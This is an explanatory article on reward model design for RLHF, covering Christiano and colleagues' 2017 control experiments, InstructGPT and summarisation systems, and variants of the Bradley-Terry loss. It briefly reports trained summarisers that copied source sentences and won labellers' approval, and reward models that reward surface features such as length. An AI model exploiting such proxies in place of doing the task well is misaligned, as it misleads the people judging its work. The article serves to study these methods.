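# Reward model design from simulated control tasks to text generation

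## The two settings and the systems that connect them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system toward a goal that nobody has managed to write as a formula. People compare samples of the system's behaviour. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which sample they will prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the system to score well with the reward model. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind worked out the design in 2017 and 2018 on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI adapted it for language models between 2019 and 2022, and the release of ChatGPT made it widely known. In 2026 it is one part of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The online RLHF Book lists it alongside supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

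### Acting for a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation at each step, such as the last few screen images of a video game, and takes an action, such as a joystick move. It chooses actions using a policy, now usually a neural network that takes the observation as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward. An episode runs from a starting state to an end point, such as the end of a game. The sequence of observations and actions in an episode is called a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is called the return. The sum often includes a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Training runs the policy many times and changes its parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more probable.

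The score can serve as the reward in an Atari game, but for many tasks someone has to design one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to express a clean table as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote it. OpenAI's blog post on the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a small trial of learning from human comparisons instead. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip by the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The robot flipped, but much less elegantly, in their view, than when it had learned from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. This was a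 single task judged by the method's inventors, but it shows why comparisons are useful when people can recognise a good backflip at sight but have trouble defining one.

Demonstrations are another approach to the problem, since an algorithm can imitate them or infer a reward from them. This fails when people can't perform the task, and few people can control a body that has many joints and is shaped nothing like their own. A person could also give the rewards directly, but a policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could practically watch. Christiano and colleagues therefore had people judge a small sample of the behaviour and trained a network to predict their judgements of the rest. They asked people to compare pairs of clips because comparisons were more consistent than absolute scores.

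The reward model is a network that takes in a piece of behaviour and puts out a number. To connect these numbers with human choices, the designers used the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If one item scores z points above another, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is σ(z), which is 50% for equal scores, about 73% for a lead of one point and about 95% for a lead of three. Statisticians call this assumption the Bradley-Terry model. The softmax extends it to longer lists by giving each item a probability equal to e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the items. With two items, it reduces to the logistic function.

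### The training loop of 2017

Christiano and colleagues' system has two networks, the policy and the reward model (which their paper often calls a "reward predictor"), and runs three asynchronous processes in parallel.

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, out of the recorded trajectories and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair.
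3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far, or on Atari to the latest 3,000, and passes the new parameters back to the first process.

The loop starts from a policy that acts at random. On the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from this stage. The rate then fell during training, but comparisons continued because an improving policy keeps reaching situations that the reward model has no data on. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair, so a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that a person had to review about 0.1% of the behaviour.

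The researchers took care to make the comparisons the only source of information about the goal. They covered the score on the Atari screen. They also stopped ending an episode when a robot fell over, since such an ending gives the agent information about the task even when it sees no reward.

### Two older lines of work

Preference-based reinforcement learning had existed for several years by then. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two independent 2011 papers, by Akrour and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues describe their algorithm as following the same basic approach as Akrour's group in 2012 and 2014, and their way of questioning people as close to that of Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012). The older systems were much smaller. Akrour's group worked on continuous problems with four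 degrees of freedom and small discrete ones, where they could assume that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Wilson's group drew its "human" answers from its own statistical model. Akrour's group also asked people to compare whole trajectories. Because the 2017 experiments used short clips instead, they gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort.

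Reward models for text also draw on learning to rank, the branch of machine learning that orders search results. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) credit it for their reward modelling in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. A ranking model scores documents for a query, and researchers fit the scores to people's explicit judgments or clicks. A language system's reward model is very nearly the same, with a prompt in place of the query and responses in place of the documents. But a search engine uses the scores to sort existing documents, while reinforcement learning uses them to train a model to write new text that scores highly.

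### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens: ρ(x₀ … xₙ₋₁) = ∏ₖ ρ(xₖ | x₀ … xₖ₋₁). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that such a model already defines a policy. Given a prompt x, it produces a response y with probability ρ(y|x) = ρ(xy)/ρ(x).

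The terms of reinforcement learning carry over to text generation. The prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, and the next state is the old text with that token added. GPT-2, the model that Ziegler and colleagues trained, has 50,257 possible actions at each step, compared with at most 18 for an Atari player. In the summarisation system of Stiennon and colleagues, the episode ends when the policy produces an end-of-text token, and the reward model then scores the whole summary. The discount factor is 1, so the delay does not reduce the reward's value.

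A designer can also treat the entire response as one action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls its setting a "bandit environment", in which the agent makes one choice and receives one reward before the episode ends. Kaufmann and colleagues describe both approaches and note that the bandit version is a special case of the token-by-token one. Working systems mix the two. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, score the whole response but also apply a penalty at each token.

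Text generation has no external environment. A simulated robot has to learn by trial what happens when it pushes a joint too hard, whereas appending a token has only one possible result, which is known in advance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also explains that, in the standard setup, the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model has just written.

The reward also becomes sparse in text generation. In the control tasks, the reward model scored every time step, and a clip's score was the sum over its steps. People compared only whole clips, but over many comparisons the network could learn to assign credit to the states that tended to appear in preferred clips. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that this can give the policy a conveniently graded signal, which the bandit setting cannot directly produce. A language model receives a single score for a whole summary,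 and the algorithm has to determine which tokens contributed to it. However, text comparisons are cleaner for the human because both responses answer the same prompt, whereas the two clips in a robot comparison generally began in different states, so one robot might have had a better start.

The change in starting point perhaps has the widest consequences. The Atari and robot policies of 2017 began with random movements, so they had no existing skill to lose. A pretrained language model can already write fluent English, and careless training can destroy that ability. Designers therefore keep a copy of the initial model as a reference, ρ, and measure how far the policy, π, has moved from it by the KL divergence, KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)), where the sum runs over all possible responses y to a prompt x. This is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of the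 ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two models agree, and is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. At 6 nats, a typical response is about 400 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. All the language systems described here subtract a penalty for this divergence from the reward.

Text also lacks an objective score for checking a reward model. On Atari, the researchers could hide the score during training and consult it afterwards, but the only check on a reward model for summaries is more human judgment. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, see this move from control to language as the method's primary risk, because optimization techniques from a field with clear notions of success are now applied to goals that are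 vague or disputed. The first large experiment with text gives their concern some support.

### Five systems, 2017 to 2022

Christiano and colleagues tested their loop on eight robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo and on seven Atari games. With 700 human comparisons per robot task, the policies came close to ones trained on the true reward. The games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. Human feedback beat training on the score in the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress toward passing another car, but in Qbert the policy never got past the first level. Each curve for human labels comes from a single run, so the evidence is thin in places. The robot tasks were also an easy test. For the Hopper, contractors had instructions to prefer movement to the right and to break ties by height, which comes close to specifying a reward function. The backflip and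 a variant of Enduro are better evidence that the method can do what a benchmark reward cannot. In the Enduro variant, the policy learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons.

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained the policy to imitate a human expert before starting the cycle of comparisons. They tested this on nine games, with up to 6,800 labels per game. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine, and in Pong and Enduro the policies surpassed human play. Most of these labels came from a program that read the true score. When people did the labelling, the results were usually similar to those from the program's labels, but clearly worse in three games and better in one. The result most relevant to later work came from Montezuma's Revenge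 and Private Eye, two games that demand long exploration, where comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress. A policy that moves at random produces little behaviour for the judge to prefer, a problem that a pretrained language model does not have.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In their simplest tasks, the model continued a passage from a novel by 24 tokens, in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and a labeller picked the best of four continuations. After 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred the trained model to the untuned one 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. For summarisation, the researchers used 60,000 labels, and the trained models copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on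 news articles, but the researchers disagreed. They suspected that labellers were checking for copying because it was quick. On the Reddit task, the researchers' own choices matched the labellers' only 46% of the time, while they agreed with one another about 60% of the time and guessing would give 25%. The reward model had learned the labellers' preferences, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

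Stiennon and colleagues returned to the Reddit posts with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and supervised the labellers much more closely, who now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. They collected 64,832 comparisons, in large batches between training runs. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. The models trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries, which explained part of their advantage. Correcting for length lowered the preference rate by about five points, and people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries around 65% of the time.

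InstructGPT extended the task from summaries to whatever customers of OpenAI's API typed. Ouyang and colleagues found that 45.6% of the prompts asked for some piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions and only 4.2% asked for a summary. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which the researchers first used to train GPT-3. The contractors also ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts to provide data for the reward model. Labellers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, InstructGPT won 85 ± 3% of comparisons. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, which is probably a fairer comparison, since nothing else indicates to an untuned model that it should follow instructions. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data,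 preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the reward model had not merely fitted the preferences of the people who trained it. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that their procedure fits the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves.

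## The loss for comparing two items

All five systems turn human choices into a training signal with the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to longer lists. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues liken it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

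### From strengths to a loss

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the online RLHF Book, starts the derivation from a positive strength pᵢ for each item i. The probability that a judge prefers i to j is i's share of their combined strength:

P(i ≻ j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An item three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three times in four. A network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so it is easier to work with a score rᵢ and set pᵢ = e^(rᵢ), which is always positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(rᵢ) gives the logistic function:

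P(i ≻ j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Only the gap between the scores matters, so comparisons leave the zero point of the scale open.

To fit the scores, a designer looks for the network parameters that make the observed choices as probable as possible. The probability of a whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into a loss to minimise. For a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

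loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This is the cross-entropy loss used to train ordinary classifiers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Some papers write the loss as log(1 + e^(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w))).

If Δ is the preferred item's score minus the rejected item's, the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)). Each comparison thus raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected one in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong choice. That probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.05 when the preferred item leads by three points, and about 0.95 when it trails by three. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or can barely separate.

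### A sum over steps or one score for the whole

In the 2017 system, the score of a clip is a sum. The reward model r̂ gives a reward to the observation o and action a at each time step t, and the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

P̂(1 ≻ 2) = exp Σ r̂(o¹ₜ, a¹ₜ) / [exp Σ r̂(o¹ₜ, a¹ₜ) + exp Σ r̂(o²ₜ, a²ₜ)]

The gradient of this version pushes up the score of every step in the preferred clip by the same amount, because the label doesn't show which step earned the preference. Steps get different scores only because one network scores all of them. When a posture appears equally often in preferred and rejected clips, the upward and downward pushes on its score roughly cancel, while a posture typical of preferred clips is mostly pushed up.

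Using the sum also assumes that people judge a clip by the total value of its moments, and that no moment counts for more because of its position. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out a discount amounts to modelling a person who is indifferent to when things happen within the clip, and that including a discount or inferring one from the data would have been equally reasonable.

Stiennon and colleagues used the whole-response loss given above, in which r(x, y) is a single number for a complete summary. This removes the assumption that rewards add up across steps. A summary can be accurate in every phrase and still fail because it omits the reason the person wrote the post, and one wrong name can spoil an otherwise good summary. A network that reads the entire text before scoring it can learn such interactions. The drawback is the sparse reward described earlier, since the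 reward model no longer scores individual steps.

For mathematics and other reasoning tasks, researchers later brought back finer-grained scores, but trained them on labels of correctness instead of comparisons. Lambert describes two kinds of reward model that do this. An outcome reward model predicts after each token whether the solution will end in the right answer. Its training labels come only from the final answer, so a faulty step counts as good if the solution still reaches the right answer. A process reward model grades each reasoning step as correct, neutral or incorrect, which requires a label for every step. Neither helps much with a summary or a poem, because there is no fact about whether a given sentence in one is correct.

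### Ties, discarded pairs and random answers

Judges in the 2017 experiments could declare a tie between two clips. Each label is a pair of weights, μ(1) and μ(2), that add up to one, and the loss for a pair of clips is −μ(1) log P̂(1 ≻ 2) − μ(2) log P̂(2 ≻ 1). The label puts all the weight on the preferred clip, or half on each if there is a tie. The loss for a tie is smallest when the two scores are equal, so training on ties pulls the scores together. Ties were fairly common when a program replaced the human judge on Atari games with sparse rewards, because often neither clip contained any points. Christiano and colleagues report that ties still gave the reward model significant information as long as there were not too many.

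Discarding the "can't tell" pairs makes sense if that answer means the judge learned nothing from the clips. Recording it as a tie would have trained the model to give equal scores to clips the judge could not compare.

The third feature was an allowance for mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the predicted probability to 0.9 σ(Δ) + 0.05. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, even when one clip is obviously better, whereas under the plain logistic function the error rate shrinks toward zero as the gap grows. The table shows the effect for several values of Δ, the chosen item's score minus the other item's score. Losses are in nats, and "push" is the size of the gradient.

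| Lead of the chosen item (Δ) | Probability, plain | Probability, with random answers | Loss, plain | Loss, with random answers | Push, plain | Push, with random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.907 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.093 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
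| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.050 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

The term hardly matters for ordinary pairs. With a one-point lead, for example, it changes the predicted probability from 0.731 to 0.708. It matters more when a label contradicts a confident prediction. At a gap of 10 points, the plain loss is about 10 nats and keeps growing with the gap, while the modified loss never exceeds 3. The modified loss also becomes nearly flat, so training in effect treats the label as a mistake and largely ignores it. This protects the reward model from careless judges, but it also means that a correct label does little to fix a confident error. Christiano and colleagues say the term helped in early experiments, but none of their published ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) isolates it.

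Stiennon and colleagues used the plain logistic loss, with none of these features. Labellers chose one of two summaries, and a "can't tell" option was probably less necessary because both summaries dealt with the same post. The labels were still noisy, since even the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of pairs. The random-answer term was meant for mistakes on clear cases, but much of this disagreement was presumably about summaries of similar quality, where the logistic function already predicts split opinions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the lack of ties first among the loss's limitations, since the model has to treat one of two equally good responses as better.

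### Why not ask for a score?

Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons worked much better than numerical scores for training a reward model on the MuJoCo robot tasks, even though a rating from 1 to 10 seems to contain more information than a choice between two items. Scores would also make the Bradley-Terry model unnecessary, because the reward model can be trained on them by regression. The test favoured scores by using each clip's true total reward, taken from the simulator, which the reward model was trained to predict by minimising the squared error. It used 700 simulated labels and five runs per task. They thought comparisons probably did better because the size of the rewards varied a great deal, which makes regression hard, while a comparison only requires the model to get the order right. On Atari, where they had clipped the rewards so that little more than the sign remained,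 the two methods gave different results from game to game, but neither was consistently ahead.

This ablation used a program's exact totals, so it did not test whether people can give good ratings. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers for scores from 1 to 10 in an earlier version of their text experiments and ran into several problems. Two good labellers would often rank samples in roughly the same order but give them different scores, so the scores needed normalising. Many scores could cluster on a few values such as 7 and 8, and a careless worker could then pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The scores also drifted during training as labellers adjusted to the policy's changing samples, so a 7 given late in training did not mean the same as a 7 given at the start. A choice between two samples is less exposed to this drift because the labeller sees both at once. Ziegler and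 colleagues switched to comparisons, which were almost as useful as numerical scores in their synthetic tests.

Comparisons can drift too. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that a person's preferences can shift while they label many examples in a row, though training treats each label as independent. Stiennon and colleagues trained on comparisons but also had labellers rate finished summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. These ratings show where a model is weak, which a win rate cannot do.

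In the control experiments, researchers also had to decide how much behaviour to show in each comparison. When Christiano and colleagues cut the clips on the robot tasks to single frames, performance dropped sharply, and they estimate that matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. Judges needed some time just to understand a very short clip, while for longer clips the judging time grew roughly in line with length. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest clip length at which judging time had begun to grow linearly. Atari judges also found longer clips easier to compare because they gave more context. For text, the natural unit is the complete response, so the designers of the language systems did not face this choice.

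### Do people add up rewards?

The summed form assumes that a person prefers the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al., 2022) proposes that people instead judge by regret, meaning how far the agent's actions fall short of the best ones available. Its model replaces the reward at each step with the optimal advantage, which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, and keeps the rest of the logistic formula the same.

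*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example in which two clips have the same total reward of −2, but one of them has a regret of 4. This would happen if an agent lost one point per step and walked two steps away from its goal in one clip and two steps toward it in the other. Each step away leaves the agent two steps further from the goal than a step toward it would have, so the regret is 4 in the first clip and zero in the second. The summed model predicts that people will be split evenly between the two clips, which is hard to believe.

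Knox and colleagues found that the regret model described actual human preferences better and led to better learned reward functions. They left using it with deep networks to future work, so the result does not show that it would have improved the 2017 system. Regret is also harder to use because computing it requires the value of the best possible behaviour under the current reward estimate, which changes whenever the estimate does. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) attributes the summed model's continued appeal to its simplicity and the amount of research already built on it.

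The dispute mostly disappears for language models. The 2023 paper shows that the regret model reduces to the summed one when the environment is deterministic, both segments start from the same state, and both run to the end of the episode. Robot clips usually fail the last two conditions. Two complete responses to one prompt meet all three, since they start from the same prompt, run to the end, and are built by appending tokens, which is deterministic. The 2025 paper also cites a proof that the predominant method for fine-tuning language models on human feedback follows from either assumption. The objection could still apply to long conversations, where a person may judge a response by how it affects later turns.

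### One scale for everyone

Other objections apply to text at least as strongly as to control. If A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, then A must lead C by two, and the model must predict that 88% of judges will choose A over C. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that this restriction arises because n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own probability, but the model has only n − 1 free parameters. With ten responses, it has to describe 45 probabilities with nine numbers.

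The survey gives rock-paper-scissors as an example of a failure, because no set of scores can reproduce the results. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, so training loses a strong and regular pattern. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that human preferences form such cycles when different attributes dominate different comparisons. A judge might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity, and C over A for brevity.

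Disagreement between people causes a different problem, because the score mixes how many people prefer a response with how strongly they prefer it. Suppose that 60 of 100 judges strongly prefer the shorter of two responses and 40 strongly prefer the longer one. The fitted gap between the two scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. The gap could be the same if all 100 judges were nearly indifferent but leaned slightly toward the shorter response. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the different types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

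*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a single judge's label does not record which quality decided the comparison. The reward model has to infer this from patterns across similar examples, and it can learn to reward surface features, such as length, that happen to correlate with the preferred responses.

Defenders of the model mostly accept these points. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, not a claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) recounts statisticians' proof that fitting the model recovers the true scores when the data follow its assumptions, but this does little to answer someone who doubts those assumptions. The better defence is a practical one, that the usual reinforcement learning algorithms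 need one number for each response, and any method that produces one must somehow reduce cyclic and conflicting preferences to that number.

A pairwise model reads both responses together and predicts the winner instead of giving each response a single score, so it can represent a cycle of preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes how Munos and colleagues build on this by treating training as a two-player game instead of maximising a score. There is little evidence yet that pairwise models predict preferences better. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reproduces DeepSeek's results for two reward models with 27 billion parameters. The pairwise model averaged 69.0 on four benchmarks and the Bradley-Terry model 68.6. Without RewardBench, a benchmark with known training-data contamination, the Bradley-Terry model led by 64.3 to 62.9. These benchmarks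 fix a winner for each pair in advance, so they may not reward the ability to represent a cycle, but the results give a designer no strong reason to switch to a pairwise model.

### Is the right order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, ask why a formula for ranking competitors should work in reward modelling. The formula has plenty of data in public chatbot rankings, one of which covered 130 models with more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in a single comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for it. The method works only because a network computes the score from features of the text, so comparisons between other responses help score new ones. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions,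 such a network's score differences approach the true ones as the data grow.

They then argue that this is more than a designer needs. To pick the best response, a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, and any loss that achieves this is sufficient. Their alternative ignores the pairing and labels every preferred response "won" and every rejected one "lost". It trains an ordinary classifier on single responses and uses the classifier's log-odds of winning as the reward.

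Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six base language models and two datasets. Existing reward models replaced human annotators, with error rates from 5% to 38%. The reward models being tested were small networks or decision trees that took numerical representations of the text as input. For each prompt, the researchers generated 500 responses, kept the one with the highest score and measured its quality with the annotator model. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but real preference data are usually noisier than that, which favours the classifier.

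But picking the best of 500 responses depends only on their order, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between their rewards. Ziegler and colleagues show that the ideal policy under such a penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then normalizes. With β = 1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds against its rival by 2.7, and a two-point lead by 7.4. Two reward models that agree on every ranking can therefore train different policies. Sun and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning because 12,000 fine-tuning runs would have cost too much, so their experiments don't show whether the classifier would keep its advantage there.

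Language systems nearly always compare two responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues also found in simulations that comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were very similar. However, their annotator was a program that could score any response, and a person might find it much harder to judge whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre poem.

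### Margins, ordinal scores and several objectives

Most recent alternatives keep the Bradley-Terry loss and add information that a bare choice leaves out. The simplest addition is a margin m for how much better the preferred response was:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)

If an annotator rated one response 5 and the other 2, the margin m could be 3. When the reward model scores the preferred response three points higher, the loss is then 0.69 nats instead of 0.05, so training keeps widening the gap. Meta used a margin for Llama 2 in 2023 but, according to Lambert, removed it for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished after scaling.

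*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets the margin without asking anyone for ratings. Its reward model can still generate text, and the margin depends on how much more probable the preferred response is than the rejected one under that model. If the rejected response is more probable, the margin is negative and the label has less influence. Like the random-answer term of 2017, this weakens labels that conflict with what the model has already learned. On dialogue in which a language model plays a character, the paper reports a 13% improvement over plain Bradley-Terry in ranking preferences. The method also adds training pairs that the reward model selects from unlabelled data, so the margin may not account for all of the improvement.

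Label smoothing is also related to the random-answer term. It replaces a label of 1 with about 0.95, which discourages extreme predictions but does not cap the loss. When the label contradicts a prediction with a gap of 10 points, the loss is still 9.5 nats, compared with 3 under the 2017 formula.

Ordinal models score a response with a probability distribution over grades instead of a single number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* has a language model grade each response from 1 to 9 and uses the probability it assigns to each digit. The predicted preference is the probability that a grade drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response. Bradley-Terry is a special case of the general approach, in which the quality of every response follows a bell-like curve of one fixed shape (a Gumbel distribution). A distribution can have two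 peaks when annotators disagree, which a single number cannot express. It could also represent ties, but the training objective counts equal grades as a failure to predict the preference. On a model with 32 billion parameters, replacing the ordinal loss with Bradley-Terry lowered accuracy by 1.1% to 2.1%. The paper also refines the method by using labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie the grades to absolute quality.

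The multi-objective approach scores several qualities separately. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained one network with two outputs. One is a single score, trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other predicts ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Trained on the ratings alone, a model with 2 billion parameters reached only 50.6% to 55.8% on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Joint training improved both outputs, and the single score was enough at test time.

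The table compares each of these variants with plain Bradley-Terry on the same base model. The figures from Zhang and colleagues are averages on RewardBench for the 2-billion-parameter model. Those from the ordinal paper are averages on a role-play test for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Variant | Source | Training data | Plain Bradley-Terry | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Zhang and colleagues | 400,000 comparisons | 68.2 | 70.2 |
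| Margin | Zhang and colleagues | 40,000 comparisons | 64.2 | 66.1 |
| Label smoothing | Zhang and colleagues | 400,000 comparisons | 68.2 | 70.6 |
| Label smoothing | Zhang and colleagues | 40,000 comparisons | 64.2 | 61.1 |
| Joint attribute ratings | Zhang and colleagues | 400,000 comparisons plus ratings | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| Joint attribute ratings | Zhang and colleagues | 40,000 comparisons plus ratings | 64.2 | 71.0 |
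| Margin | *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | role-play only | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| Ordinal grades | *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | role-play only | 63.5 | 64.3 |
| Ordinal grades with quality labels | *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | role-play only | 63.5 | 65.4 |
| Ordinal grades with quality labels | *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | role-play and general | 66.3 | 70.2 |

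Changing only the formula gains about two points at best, and label smoothing worsened results on the smaller dataset. On role-play data, the ordinal loss performed about the same as a simple margin. The larger gains came with extra annotation, such as the attribute ratings that Zhang and colleagues added, so they don't show that the Bradley-Terry loss uses comparisons badly. Some weaknesses also remained under every loss. On the hard chat questions in RewardBench, the best single score in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 2-billion-parameter models picked the better response only 45.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

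Lambert concludes that researchers have modified the loss in many popular works but have not settled on a single best practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still describes the most common objective for reward models as based on Bradley-Terry.

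## Comparing several samples at once

The Bradley-Terry loss takes two items, but a judge can compare more, and the number varied between systems. In the Atari and robot experiments of 2017, people compared two clips at a time. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four responses in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues returned to two in 2020. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses.

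### Why four responses but only two clips

Ziegler and colleagues had labellers compare four responses at a time so that they would read and understand the prompt only once for several responses. In the summarisation tasks, the source text ran to 500 tokens at most and each summary to 75. At those lengths, comparing two summaries took 650 tokens of reading and comparing four took 800, so the labeller saw twice as many summaries for 23% more reading. The benefit was smaller in the style tasks, where the prompts were short. With a 48-token passage and 24-token continuations, comparing four continuations takes 50% more reading than comparing two.

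Clips have no real equivalent of a prompt. Christiano and colleagues' contractors read a task description of one or two sentences before comparing several hundred to several thousand pairs, so reading it added very little time to each comparison. The clips generally began in different states, so the contractors had to work out what was happening in each one separately, and four clips would have taken about twice as long to watch as two.

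### The best-of-four loss

If the labeller picks response number b, the loss that Ziegler and colleagues used is

loss(r) = −E[ log( e^(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ e^(r(x, yᵢ)) ) ]

where E is the average over the labelled examples and the sum runs over the four responses. The equation printed in the paper lacks the minus sign. This must be a slip, since minimising the printed version would drive the probability of the chosen response toward zero.

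Suppose the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11, so the model gives the top response a probability of 0.61, the second 0.22 and the other two 0.08 each. The loss is 0.49 nats if the labeller picks the top response, 1.49 for the second and 2.49 for either of the last two. Training raises the chosen score in proportion to one minus its probability and lowers each of the others in proportion to its own probability. If the labeller picks the top response, these factors are 0.39 for the top response and 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08 for the others. The second response's score is therefore lowered the most, but the label gives no information about how the three rejected responses rank against each other.

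With two responses, the fraction is e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)), which equals the Bradley-Terry probability σ(r₁ − r₂). Christiano and colleagues had already described their formula as a special case of this rule, called the Luce-Shepard choice rule.

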